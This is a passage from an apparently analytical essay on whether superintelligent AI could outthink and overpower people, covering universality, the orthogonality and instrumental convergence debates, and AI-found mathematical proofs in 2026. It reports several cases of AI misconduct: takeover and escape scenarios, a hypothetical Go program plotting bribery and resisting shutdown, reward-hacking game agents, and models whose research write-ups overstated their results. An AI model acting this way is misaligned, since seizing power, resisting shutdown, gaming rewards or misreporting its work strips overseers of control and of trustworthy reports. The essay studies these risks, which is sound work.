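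Deutsch accepted this, except for people with serious brain defects. He said that when a problem affects so many people, the cause must be software, by which he means things like culture and interests. For example, his friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he will never want it enough to learn it. Patel pointed out that identical twins raised by different families have very similar IQs, with a correlation of 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unidentified feature of how adults treat children might be responsible, which seems implausible.

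But if Deutsch is right about the cause, software alone can stop an adult from understanding a bank slip for a lifetime, and it could presumably stop all of us from understanding an AI's plan for just as long. The plan would still be something people can understand in Deutsch's sense, even if nobody ever did.

Bostrom argued in *Science AMA series* that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that we filled that niche because we got there first. The idea is that evolution raised intelligence slowly, whereas civilisation took only a few thousand years once a species was clever enough to start one. Our brains had little time to improve during those years, so we are probably just above the minimum.

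Deutsch's account of prehistory counts against this. He says our ancestors could already think hundreds of thousands of years ago, when they were making clothes and campfires, but made almost no progress because their cultures suppressed new ideas. If so, human brains were good enough for civilisation long before it began, and we can infer little from when it began about how close we are to the minimum.

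Bostrom's claim could also be true without contradicting universality. The first ship able to cross the Atlantic was probably not a very good one, and better ships made the same crossing faster. Likewise, the first species able to understand everything might be barely able to, and other minds might do it far more quickly.

### Equipment and speed

Some people who share Deutsch's conclusion say that future AI will work faster than we do, remember more and pass knowledge directly between copies of itself, but won't have a better kind of intelligence, because it will do the same sorts of thinking. They add that if an AI produced something it could never explain to anyone, the output wouldn't be a solution, just as a proof that no other mathematician can follow isn't a superior proof.

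The view that people can understand any solution is plausible for proofs, because convincing other people is part of what a proof is for. It is much less plausible for an air conditioner, which cools the room whether or not anyone in it understands compressors. If "solution" means something that people can understand, the view is true by definition, but we would then need another word for a plan that worked against us and that nobody could explain.

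Better equipment could also make an enormous difference by itself. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines a human mind running 10,000 times faster. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. A thousand years of thinking would take it a tenth of a year, or a little over five weeks. At a million times human speed, the same thousand years would take less than nine hours. Bostrom adds that at 10,000 times, you could watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours. (From a height of one metre it would be about an hour and a quarter.)

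If a committee met once a week to decide what to do about the faster mind, the mind would have the equivalent of 192 years to think between meetings.

People could try to compensate by working in larger groups, but many kinds of thinking are hard to divide up. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, compares ways of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who worked ten times faster would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching separately would be only a bit quicker than one. If a tenth of the thousand years consists of steps that each depend on the one before, that part would take a hundred years however many people worked on it.

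Understanding a solution is usually much quicker than finding it, and mathematicians have already simplified some proofs that AI found. But if an AI took five weeks to find a solution that people would need a thousand years to discover, and following it took only 1% of that time, people would still need ten years to follow it.

Deutsch calls worries about hardware a fallacy, because the technology that speeds up AI will speed up human thought too. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. Even if it is possible, it may not happen in time. A program runs faster as soon as someone installs faster chips, and there is no comparable upgrade for a brain. People could hand the work to a computer as fast as the AI, but that would probably be another AI, which they would also have to trust.

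The faster mind would still have to wait for physical events. If it ordered laboratory equipment with next-day delivery, it would wait the equivalent of 27 years. As in the centuries before air conditioning, much depends on how much of the delay comes from thinking. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, suggested that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If so, a fast mind would remove that limit.

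### What universality would change

Universality clearly rules out only the strongest of the four senses of "cannot discover". It implies that people could understand any solution if someone explained it for long enough. They could also, in principle, find any solution by themselves, although Deutsch told Patel that having unlimited horizons "does not guarantee that we will get anywhere". People might never make the right guess.

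The other two senses still apply if people can understand any solution. Admiral Leahy was as much a universal explainer as the physicists who built the atomic bomb, but he didn't recognise that it would work. Universality also sets no limit on how long people may need, so an AI could find a solution and use it before they caught up.

The dominance step needs only one of these milder senses to be true. If people are universal explainers, that has not stopped some of them from defeating others in war. Deutsch himself says that AIs with general intelligence could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". He is optimistic mainly because he expects most of them to be decent if they grow up in an open society with full rights, which is a claim about their goals.

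His one argument about their ability to win is that forcing a mind to direct all its creativity at one obsession makes it worse at dealing with unforeseen difficulties, so an AI that cared only about paperclips would be a poor opponent. His evidence is the long stagnation of prehistoric societies. But those societies punished new ideas of every kind, whereas an AI with one fixed goal could welcome any idea that served that goal.

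Universality would still weaken the comparison with chimpanzees. Nobody can explain a vaccine to a chimpanzee, but people could eventually follow an honest explanation of any AI's plan. This assumes that the AI can explain its plan. Deutsch doesn't believe that today's AI thinks, and a chess program can win without being able to explain why its moves are good.

Where an explanation is available, people could refuse to let an AI act until they understood its proposal. If Deutsch is right, they would always understand it eventually. In the example above, that would take ten years, and everyone with such an AI would have to agree to wait.

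## Whether the risk argument uses "intelligence" in two senses

Deutsch expects most AIs to turn out decent, and many people similarly hope that a mind clever enough to take over the world would also be clever enough to see that it shouldn't. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that we can't count on this. Müller and Cannon object that the thesis is true only in a sense of "intelligence" that makes it useless to the risk argument.

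An argument that uses a word in two senses can fail even if each premise is true. For example, someone might argue that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark. The conclusion is false, since crows have black feathers. Both premises are true, but "light" means "not heavy" in the first and "pale" in the second.

### The soldier and the general

Müller and Cannon's version of the risk argument has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is realistic and would escape human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that such an AI could have more or less any final goal, apart from oddities such as the goal of being stupid. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but each for a different sense of "intelligence".

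The first premise uses "intelligence" in a general sense, to mean more of what people have. The second uses it in an instrumental sense, since Bostrom introduced the orthogonality thesis by equating intelligence with skill at reasoning about means. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) connects the thesis with David Hume, who argued that reason serves the passions and can't produce them.

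Repairing the argument requires using one sense of "intelligence" in both premises, and Müller and Cannon try each in turn. If both premises mean general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals, and someone brought up to count grains of sand might decide that this was a waste of a life. A mind much more intelligent than ours should be able to do the same. Saying that general intelligence includes the instrumental kind doesn't help, because the thesis would then apply only to the instrumental part.

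Now suppose intelligence is instrumental throughout. AlphaGo was superhuman at finding good moves, but it threatened nobody because it had no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to recognize that it had an opponent and a power supply, and that it could tamper with both. Müller and Cannon call this stepping outside a frame, and they illustrate it with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, and his problem is always to fight and stay alive. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon think only a mind like the general's could endanger humanity, and they see no reason why such a mind would not question its own goals too.

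Müller and Cannon's main example is an imaginary program called AlphaGo+++. In the usual stories about AI risk, such a program could realise that it might win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet it apparently couldn't realise that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that it should avoid stabbing people because stabbing hurts them. Müller and Cannon consider this limit on what it can realise arbitrary. They think nobody has yet produced a sound argument that superintelligence threatens human existence, though they accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage.

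### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied two months later in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. In the standard scenarios, all of the AI's reasoning serves its goal, including its reasoning about bribes and power supplies. Häggström can't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he sees no need for a second kind. The general fits this account quite well. She gives up the battle to win the war, so she changes the frame while keeping the same goal.

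He then points out that "the AI can think this" could mean either that the AI can consider whether a claim is true or that it can come to accept the claim. A superintelligent Go program can consider anything people can, including whether killing everyone is bad. But greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone isn't bad so long as the number of wins stays the same. The program's intelligence would therefore lead it to reject the claim that killing everyone is bad.

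The reply works even if "bad" keeps its ordinary meaning, which has nothing to do with Go. It therefore doesn't depend on what looks like a trick with the word. Häggström agrees that the program could work out that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments or reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering. That would give it no reason to hold back, because its only goal is to win at Go.

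Häggström also explains why reflection usually wouldn't change the goal. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips asks itself whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It can only compare the two by how many paperclips each would produce. If it would make a billion by keeping its goal and a thousand by switching, it keeps its goal. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why such a clever AI couldn't rise above this narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must always have been something more like "make paperclips until you find something worthier".

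The same explanation applies to Müller and Cannon's own example of an adult who lets a child win at chess. The adult already cares more about the child's enjoyment than about winning. Another parent might play as hard as possible to teach the child that life is tough. Both parents consider more than the game, but they act differently because they already wanted different things.

Häggström does allow exceptions. In one example, a stronger AI orders the paperclip maximizer to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, the stronger AI will destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximizer gives up its goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, count such cases against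 a strong version of the thesis, on which intelligence and goals can combine freely in any environment. The weak version requires only that some suitable environment exists for each combination. In the paperclip case, at least, the AI gives up its old goal because doing so serves that goal, not because of the kind of moral insight that Müller and Cannon had in mind.

His account of people is less convincing. He suggests that we revise our goals because we are confused about what we want, and that a superintelligence would not be. (His closest human comparison for the AI's single-mindedness is an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin.) But an AI could be confused too. If its goals come from training instead of an explicit instruction, they may be vague and inconsistent, and reflection could change them a great deal.

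Häggström partly allows for this with an idea he credits to the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, that an AI's goal might drift as the AI reflects, until it settles. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the AI could settle on almost any goal. At the other extreme, every sufficiently intelligent mind would settle on the same one. If there were a few goals an AI could settle on, developers would have to work out which were good and give the AI a starting goal close to one of them.

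### If there are moral facts

The reply assumes that an agent has only its own goals to judge by. If moral realists are correct that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone wants, there might be an independent standard. Häggström concedes that this leaves a question open. He also concedes that his answer to Lindenfors was slightly circular, because it assumed that an AI could have a stable final goal of making paperclips.

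However, he thinks realism alone wouldn't be enough. A sufficiently intelligent mind would also have to be able to learn the moral truth, and learning it would have to make that mind act accordingly. He calls these claims together the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and is sceptical of them. The 2023 post *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* is more sympathetic. It argues that if realism is true, a very smart and rational agent would discover that something, such as pleasure, was worth pursuing, and would pursue it. It gives the orthogonality thesis only about a 50% chance of being true.

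*Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Leonard Dung, 2024) cites a survey of professional philosophers on moral realism and moral internalism. In its strong form, internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some reason or motivation to do it. Among specialists in the foundations of ethics, 65% accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung expects realists to be especially likely to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

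Dung argues that internalism wouldn't protect us anyway. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers and give good advice, yet feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but say that the professor isn't making sincere moral judgements. Similarly, an AI could declare that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, and internalism would imply only that it hadn't meant what it said.

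Even an AI that did act on the moral truth might not spare us. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of what would happen if morality required as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce much less pleasure than the same amount of matter could in another form, so a perfectly moral AI would have reason to replace us. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the AI would keep the Milky Way for people and animals and convert nearly everything else into whatever produces the most pleasure.

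Häggström concludes that uncertainty about morality reduces the risk without removing it. For example, suppose there is a 30% chance that moral truth would restrain a superintelligence, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it would not. The overall risk is then 7%.

### Whether "which goal should I have?" has a solution

Under the solution-finding definition, a mind can have the combination that Müller and Cannon think impossible. Bribing the opponent is a solution that a Go player wouldn't expect, so a general ability to find such solutions includes some ability to look beyond the game's legal moves. But the definition covers only means, so it doesn't favour any particular end. A program trained on Go might never find this solution, depending on how far its abilities carry over to other problems.

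Müller and Cannon could reply that choosing a goal is a problem too, and that a mind better than ours at solving problems should be better at this one. Whether this problem has a solution depends on what the agent is asking. If it is asking which goal would best serve what it already wants, there is usually a solution, which is to keep its present goal. If its wants are confused, it may be asking what it wants most. A better mind might work that out sooner, but the answer would still depend on which wants it started with.

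If the agent is asking which goal is objectively best, the question has an answer only if there are moral facts. If there are, a mind that could solve every problem people can solve, and more, should do at least as well at ethics as we do. It might still not act on the answer, as a doctor who knows what smoking does to the lungs may keep smoking.

An AI could be dangerous without being good at ethics. Ethics enters the argument because Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers virtually all domains, but Dung notes that an AI might overpower people by being better than them in a few strategically important areas. One could therefore replace both premises with the claim that an AI might be good enough in those areas to escape control while having goals that conflict with ours. That claim uses "intelligence" in only one sense, so Müller and Cannon's charge of ambiguity no longer applies,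 though someone still has to show that the claim is true.

Another way to avoid the ambiguity is to use a separate word for judging goals. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses "wisdom" and summarises the difference as "Wisdom governs optimization; intelligence performs it." It points out that language models have become far more capable in three years but still flatter their users and sometimes use tools unsafely. The terminology is sensible, but it can't settle how often intelligence and wisdom will occur together.

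### From possible to likely

The orthogonality thesis is only that an intelligent mind could have bad goals, whereas anyone seriously worried about AI must think such goals are reasonably likely. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other facts may depend on each other. If so, an immoral superintelligence could exist but would be hard to build, and most developers would end up with a moral one. Dung mentions, in his summary of the debate, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. This is some evidence about people, but those scientists all had human emotions and upbringings, which an AI wouldn't have.

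*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a set of tests based on science fiction, offers some evidence about machines. It argues that its results challenge the orthogonality thesis, because models with broad knowledge of the world seem to acquire common sense along with it, which makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. But Dung's amoral professor would also do very well on a written test of ethics, so a high score doesn't show that a model is motivated to act ethically.

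Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes a more ambitious argument that, like Müller and Cannon's, depends on the difficulty of deciding what is relevant. A 500-word answer using a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10,000^500 forms, or 10^2000, which is too many for any computer to check against a goal. People and language models instead consider only a few plausible next steps, and Heylighen argues that values are part of what makes a step seem plausible. A language model asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production won't propose using human flesh, because almost nothing in its training makes that a natural continuation. An AI guided only by its final goal would have no such values to narrow its options and would be overwhelmed by possibilities.

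Heylighen is right that no mind can check every possibility, but that doesn't mean whatever narrows the search must include human values. LeCun describes how chess and Go programs score possible moves and explore only the ones that look best. They do this very well without any ethics. An AI could likewise learn which plans tend to work without learning which are kind.

Dung points out that developers not only train language models to imitate people but also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for scoring well on a chosen measure. Some systems that play video games have learned to circle endlessly, collecting rewards without playing properly. They pursue a pointless goal very skilfully, as the orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect. Dung leaves open whether developers could use any reward they chose to train the much wider abilities of a superintelligence. If some of those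 abilities could develop only alongside certain goals, that would be a much stronger objection to the thesis than the fact that people can reflect on ethics.

### The wish to dominate

LeCun's objection to the risk argument also concerns goals. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain. But in February 2026 he told a conference in India that people want to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige, not because they are intelligent. Machines would want to dominate only if people built the desire into them, and "Of course, we won't do that", according to ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026). He has also pointed out that orangutans, which are clever but not social, have no such drive, and that politicians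 often have staff who are smarter than they are. Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, suggests he was just as confident that autumn.

LeCun is probably right that intelligence doesn't bring a craving for status. His claim relies on much the same separation of intelligence from goals that Bostrom makes. If intelligence doesn't make a machine ambitious, we can't assume it will make the machine kind either.

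The usual reply is that an AI could seek power without craving it, because power is useful. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain things, such as survival and resources, would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The AI researcher Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which would have a reason to protect itself even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

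Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful but denies that this is enough to show that an agent would seek to permanently disempower humanity. An agent might not pursue everything that would be useful to it, and might pursue some power without wanting that much. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

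Thorstad also criticizes attempts to prove the thesis mathematically, especially a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified version, a robot must choose permanently between sorting screws, polishing spoons and being shut down. Shutdown comes first in only two of the six possible rankings of these outcomes, so most possible preferences favour staying on.

Thorstad responds by replacing shutdown with a "Dreamland" that the robot can never leave, where it can do harmless things such as counting sheep. If there are four kinds of sheep to count, four of the six outcomes are now in Dreamland, so the best outcome is there in two-thirds of the possible rankings. By the same reasoning, most robots would choose to count sheep. A sophisticated robot would presumably see little difference between kinds of sheep, but then we can't predict what an agent will want just by counting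 its options.

This is a strong objection to the claim that almost any intelligent agent would try to seize power. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow goes further. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he accepts some convergent goals but doesn't count power-seeking among them. Still, Thorstad stays out of the bank because he has other values, and an AI that cared only about paperclips would have no other values. Even a fairly ordinary AI might care about too few of the things that restrain people.

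LeCun's example of the politician's staff has a similar weakness. A clever adviser to a less intelligent minister receives a salary, probably believes in the party and would go to prison for attempting a coup. An AI might have none of these reasons to stay loyal.

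## Whether AI has found solutions that people could not

An AI with no reason to stay loyal is dangerous only if it can find ways to win that people would miss. Nobody can safely test that in a real conflict, but for ten years AI has been finding solutions in games that people missed, and it has done the same in mathematics for much of 2026. The significance of these cases depends on why people missed the solutions. They may have needed more time, never thought of the idea, seen the solution without recognising it, or been unable to follow it even after an explanation.

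### Moves that experts misjudged

In March 2016 AlphaGo played a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, a move professionals would hardly ever have made in that position. Some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, estimated the chance that a person would play there at about one in 10,000. It won that game and won the match four games to one.

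Move 37 is a clearer example of failing to recognise a solution than Admiral Leahy's doubts about the atomic bomb. Leahy didn't know some of the physics, whereas the commentators could see the whole board. But their failure didn't last long. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the previous autumn, soon called the move beautiful, and Go players have learned from such programs ever since. Lee also won the fourth game with a move to which AlphaGo had assigned a similarly low probability, so the weaker side could surprise the stronger one too.

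Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether people could learn ideas that a machine had discovered. They used AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that had learned chess only by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in the program's internal calculations that corresponded to chess concepts, and kept the ones that appeared more in AlphaZero's games than in human games. Four grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves in those positions, they tried again with new positions, and all four did better.

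The study had four players and no control group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice. The researchers had also discarded any concept that they couldn't teach to a weaker version of AlphaZero. This sensibly avoided wasting the grandmasters' time, but it also excluded the concepts most likely to be beyond people. The study suggests that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but it doesn't establish whether they could learn all of them.

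### A limit that turned out not to exist

Suppose you have a row of light switches and a list of rules that each mention three switches, such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is on, or switch 20 is off". 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. With 100 switches there are about 10^30 settings, too many to try them all. The best method known in August 2026 took about 1.307^n steps for n switches, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026). For 100 switches that is roughly 420 billion steps, which a computer can manage, but every extra switch multiplies the work by 1.307.

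In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and others proposed that something like this would always be true. A better method might replace 1.307 with 1.2 or 1.1, but according to their Exponential Time Hypothesis there is some number above 1 that no method can get below. They had no proof. *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting* (Beame, 2024) describes the main evidence, which was that more than 50 years of effort had barely improved on brute force. After failing to find a solution for so long, computer scientists reasonably suspected that there wasn't one.

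On October 16, 2026, an OpenAI model found such an algorithm. OpenAI published it ten days later with a proof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, gives the running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). Because √log n keeps growing, the factor by which each extra switch multiplies the running time keeps falling, and it eventually drops below any number above 1.

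This multiplier falls very slowly, though. If we take the formula literally, each switch multiplies the work by about 1.31 on average when there are a million switches, and by about 1.21 when there are a trillion. The new method would become faster than the old one at a little over a million switches, when both would need a number of steps more than 100,000 digits long. The discovery overturned a basic belief about computation, but it does not yet help anyone solve real 3-SAT problems.

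Anthropic announced its own refutation a few hours after OpenAI. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, also on October 16. The two proofs were nearly identical, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, and Impagliazzo said the coincidence of dates completely shocked him. The coincidence suggests that any sufficiently strong model could by then have found the solution, although the two models had presumably also read many of the same papers.

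People missed this algorithm for 27 years, only partly because they mistakenly believed it couldn't exist. Ryan Williams of MIT, a leading researcher in the field, had long doubted the hypothesis in public and told the news agency AFP that he felt vindicated, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). He had thought a faster method might exist but hadn't found it.

But people understood the algorithm quickly once it was released. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. It is hard to simplify a proof without understanding it, so people had little trouble following a solution that they could not find themselves, at least in the time they had.

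### Saving a tiny fraction of the work

Two similar beliefs had been disproved three weeks earlier. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers on a list add up to zero. Checking, for every pair, whether the number that would cancel it is on the list takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. MIT's *6.890 Algorithmic Lower Bounds* (2014) taught students the conjecture that no method could be substantially faster. The other belief concerned finding the shortest route between every pair of towns on a map. The standard method takes about n³ steps for n towns, and researchers thought that this exponent couldn't be lowered either.

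An internal Anthropic model produced a proof that both beliefs were wrong. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published the result in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), which lowers the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. These improvements are so small that a list would need about 10^376 numbers before the work of finding three that add up to zero fell to half of n² steps. But the conjectures had ruled out any reduction in the exponents.

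Alman and Vassilevska Williams checked the model's proof, then simplified and strengthened it. This is even stronger evidence than the 3-SAT case that people could understand the solution. It also shows that experts could improve on the model's work. In chess, by contrast, an amateur who studies one of Stockfish's moves for a week is very unlikely to find a better one.

### The Riemann hypothesis

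In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann studied a function, now called the zeta function, that is closely connected to the prime numbers. He suspected that the points where it equals zero all lie on one line, apart from a family that mathematicians already understood. If he was right, a known formula for estimating the number of primes below a given number is never very far off. Mathematicians tried to prove his conjecture for 167 years.

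On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had made with Claude in about six weeks. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives the number of files as 175,187. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day.

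Claude had help from Levent Alpöge in proving the Riemann Hypothesis. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a note in which Alpöge explains that he had been trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting. He guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem, and Claude then went far beyond him. He released the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In December, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was still saying that no human fully understood it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

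Of these results, this one comes closest to the strongest sense of "cannot discover", in which people can't understand the solution even after an explanation, but it isn't very close. Much of the proof's length was padding. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version with about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length, and another with about 300,000 lines meant to be easier to read. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has been writing an account of the ideas for mathematicians. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), it is 265 pages long, with some steps still missing. If people don't understand a proof after a few weeks, that is little evidence that they never will.

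However, the people explaining the proof have had a lot of help from AI. Sernau's team used Claude, and Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini. This is fairly safe in mathematics because Lean will reject a false step whoever suggests it. An official who asked an AI to explain its own plan for a trade war would have nothing like Lean to catch a misleading explanation.

Lean also lets mathematicians verify a proof before they understand it. They know that Alpöge's proof works but are still finding out how. Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks establish that the code proves the statement but don't explain the proof. People still had to confirm that the formal statement meant what Riemann meant, but that required reading only a few lines instead of 17 million.

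### Whether people would have got there

It is much harder to say whether people could have found these solutions with more time. A second proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found without AI, might have helped to answer this. Alessandro Maria Masullo had worked on one for nearly 12 years and was planning to spend another year on it. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, a colleague posted Masullo's unfinished 940-page draft. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that readers using AI found problems in it within about eight hours, and that on page 522 Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems. People were perhaps a year or two behind AI if someone can repair the draft, but may have been a century behind if no one can.

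In 2009, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture that implies quantum computers can't vastly outperform ordinary ones at a certain class of yes-or-no problems. A startup using an internal Claude model proved it in the autumn of 2026. Aaronson was disappointed that people hadn't proved it first, and thinks they very likely would have, given more years.

His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for about 17 years when OpenAI's AI proved it that October. The conjecture says that certain systems of equations are extremely hard to solve even approximately. The AI's write-up was not very readable, but after studying it with colleagues for a few weeks, and with help from GPT-6 Astra, Moshkovitz gave a three-hour public lecture on most of the proof.

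Aaronson's estimate deserves some caution, because experts are not very good at predicting what is within reach. In August Maynard told Scientific American that he could see no route from Claude's earlier work on the zeta function to the hypothesis itself. Terence Tao of UCLA had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Both were judging how soon AI would solve the problem, and it is surely no easier to estimate when people would have done so.

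Sometimes people had missed a solution because they didn't expect it to exist. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and mathematicians came to believe that his grid-like arrangements were close to the best possible. In May 2026, an OpenAI model proved that much better ones exist. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks people's belief in the conjecture had probably held them back. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new.

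Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects many more examples of supposedly hard problems with easy solutions. He told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. If that is why people miss these solutions, part of AI's advantage is that it will spend hours on problems that people avoid out of concern for their careers. While working on the zeta function that summer, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed.

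People were still disproving conjectures of this kind themselves in 2026. The sum-product conjecture says, roughly, that if you take all the sums and all the products of pairs from a set of numbers, at least one of the two lists must be nearly as long as it could be. People showed that this is false for the real numbers (Computational Complexity, 2026). The necessary ideas already existed, but the right combination was hard to find and came from an unexpected field, and almost everyone thought the conjecture was true. Much the same could be said of the unit-distance problem, so people could have overcome the obstacles that AI overcame there too.

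The Jacobian conjecture shows how easy a solution can be to recognise after centuries, or in this case well over a century, of nobody finding it. It concerns rules that turn one set of numbers into another by addition and multiplication. The conjecture was that another such rule can always reverse the first, provided that a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. In July 2026 Alpöge posted a counterexample that he had found with Fable, a Claude model, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reproduces. It turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

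- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the rule would be reversible if the conjecture were true. But (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), which a patient high-school student could check in a few minutes. You can't tell from the result which of the three you started with, so the rule is not reversible.

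All these results meet the mildest sense of "cannot discover", since people hadn't found the solutions in the time they had. Some may also meet the second sense, that people would never have found them unaided. I doubt we will ever know which, because we can no longer see what mathematicians would have found in another hundred years without AI. None of the mathematical results so far shows that people can't recognise or understand what AI finds, so they don't contradict defenders of universality, who expect people to be able to understand any solution eventually.

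### A training method the models missed

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI could match a solution that people had already found. Researchers had recently invented a better method of training AI models. Epoch AI asked two models that had never seen the method to invent one as good, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

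Fable, apparently the same model, also found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. So a model could settle a question from the 1880s and make almost no progress on one that a few researchers had just answered. If we compare minds by the sets of problems they can solve, neither Fable nor the human research community ranks above the other, because each solved something the other had missed.

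This comparison is unfair to both sides, because a test made up of problems that one side has already solved favors that side. Epoch AI chose the problem because somebody had solved it, but most human researchers would presumably also have failed to invent that method on demand. Similarly, the famous proofs of the autumn are the ones that worked, and companies have less reason to announce the problems their models failed to solve.

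The tested models also did not produce the October and November proofs, which mostly came from internal systems. Someone who believes in a single general ability could reasonably expect those stronger systems to be better at inventing training methods too. Epoch AI tried two newer models, which did better without fully solving the task. But they already had information about the human method, so it is hard to tell how much they could have invented. The test is therefore evidence against ranking these particular models on one scale with people, but weaker evidence about whether later models will surpass people at everything.

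In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

Part of the difference is probably that proofs are easier to check. A model working on a proof can find out almost at once whether a step is valid, and try again if it isn't. A model working on a training method has to train something and see how well it turns out, which costs money each time and gives a less definite answer. The overstated write-ups fit this explanation too, because a proof that is only 15% finished doesn't pass in Lean, however well the model describes it.

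### From proofs to politics

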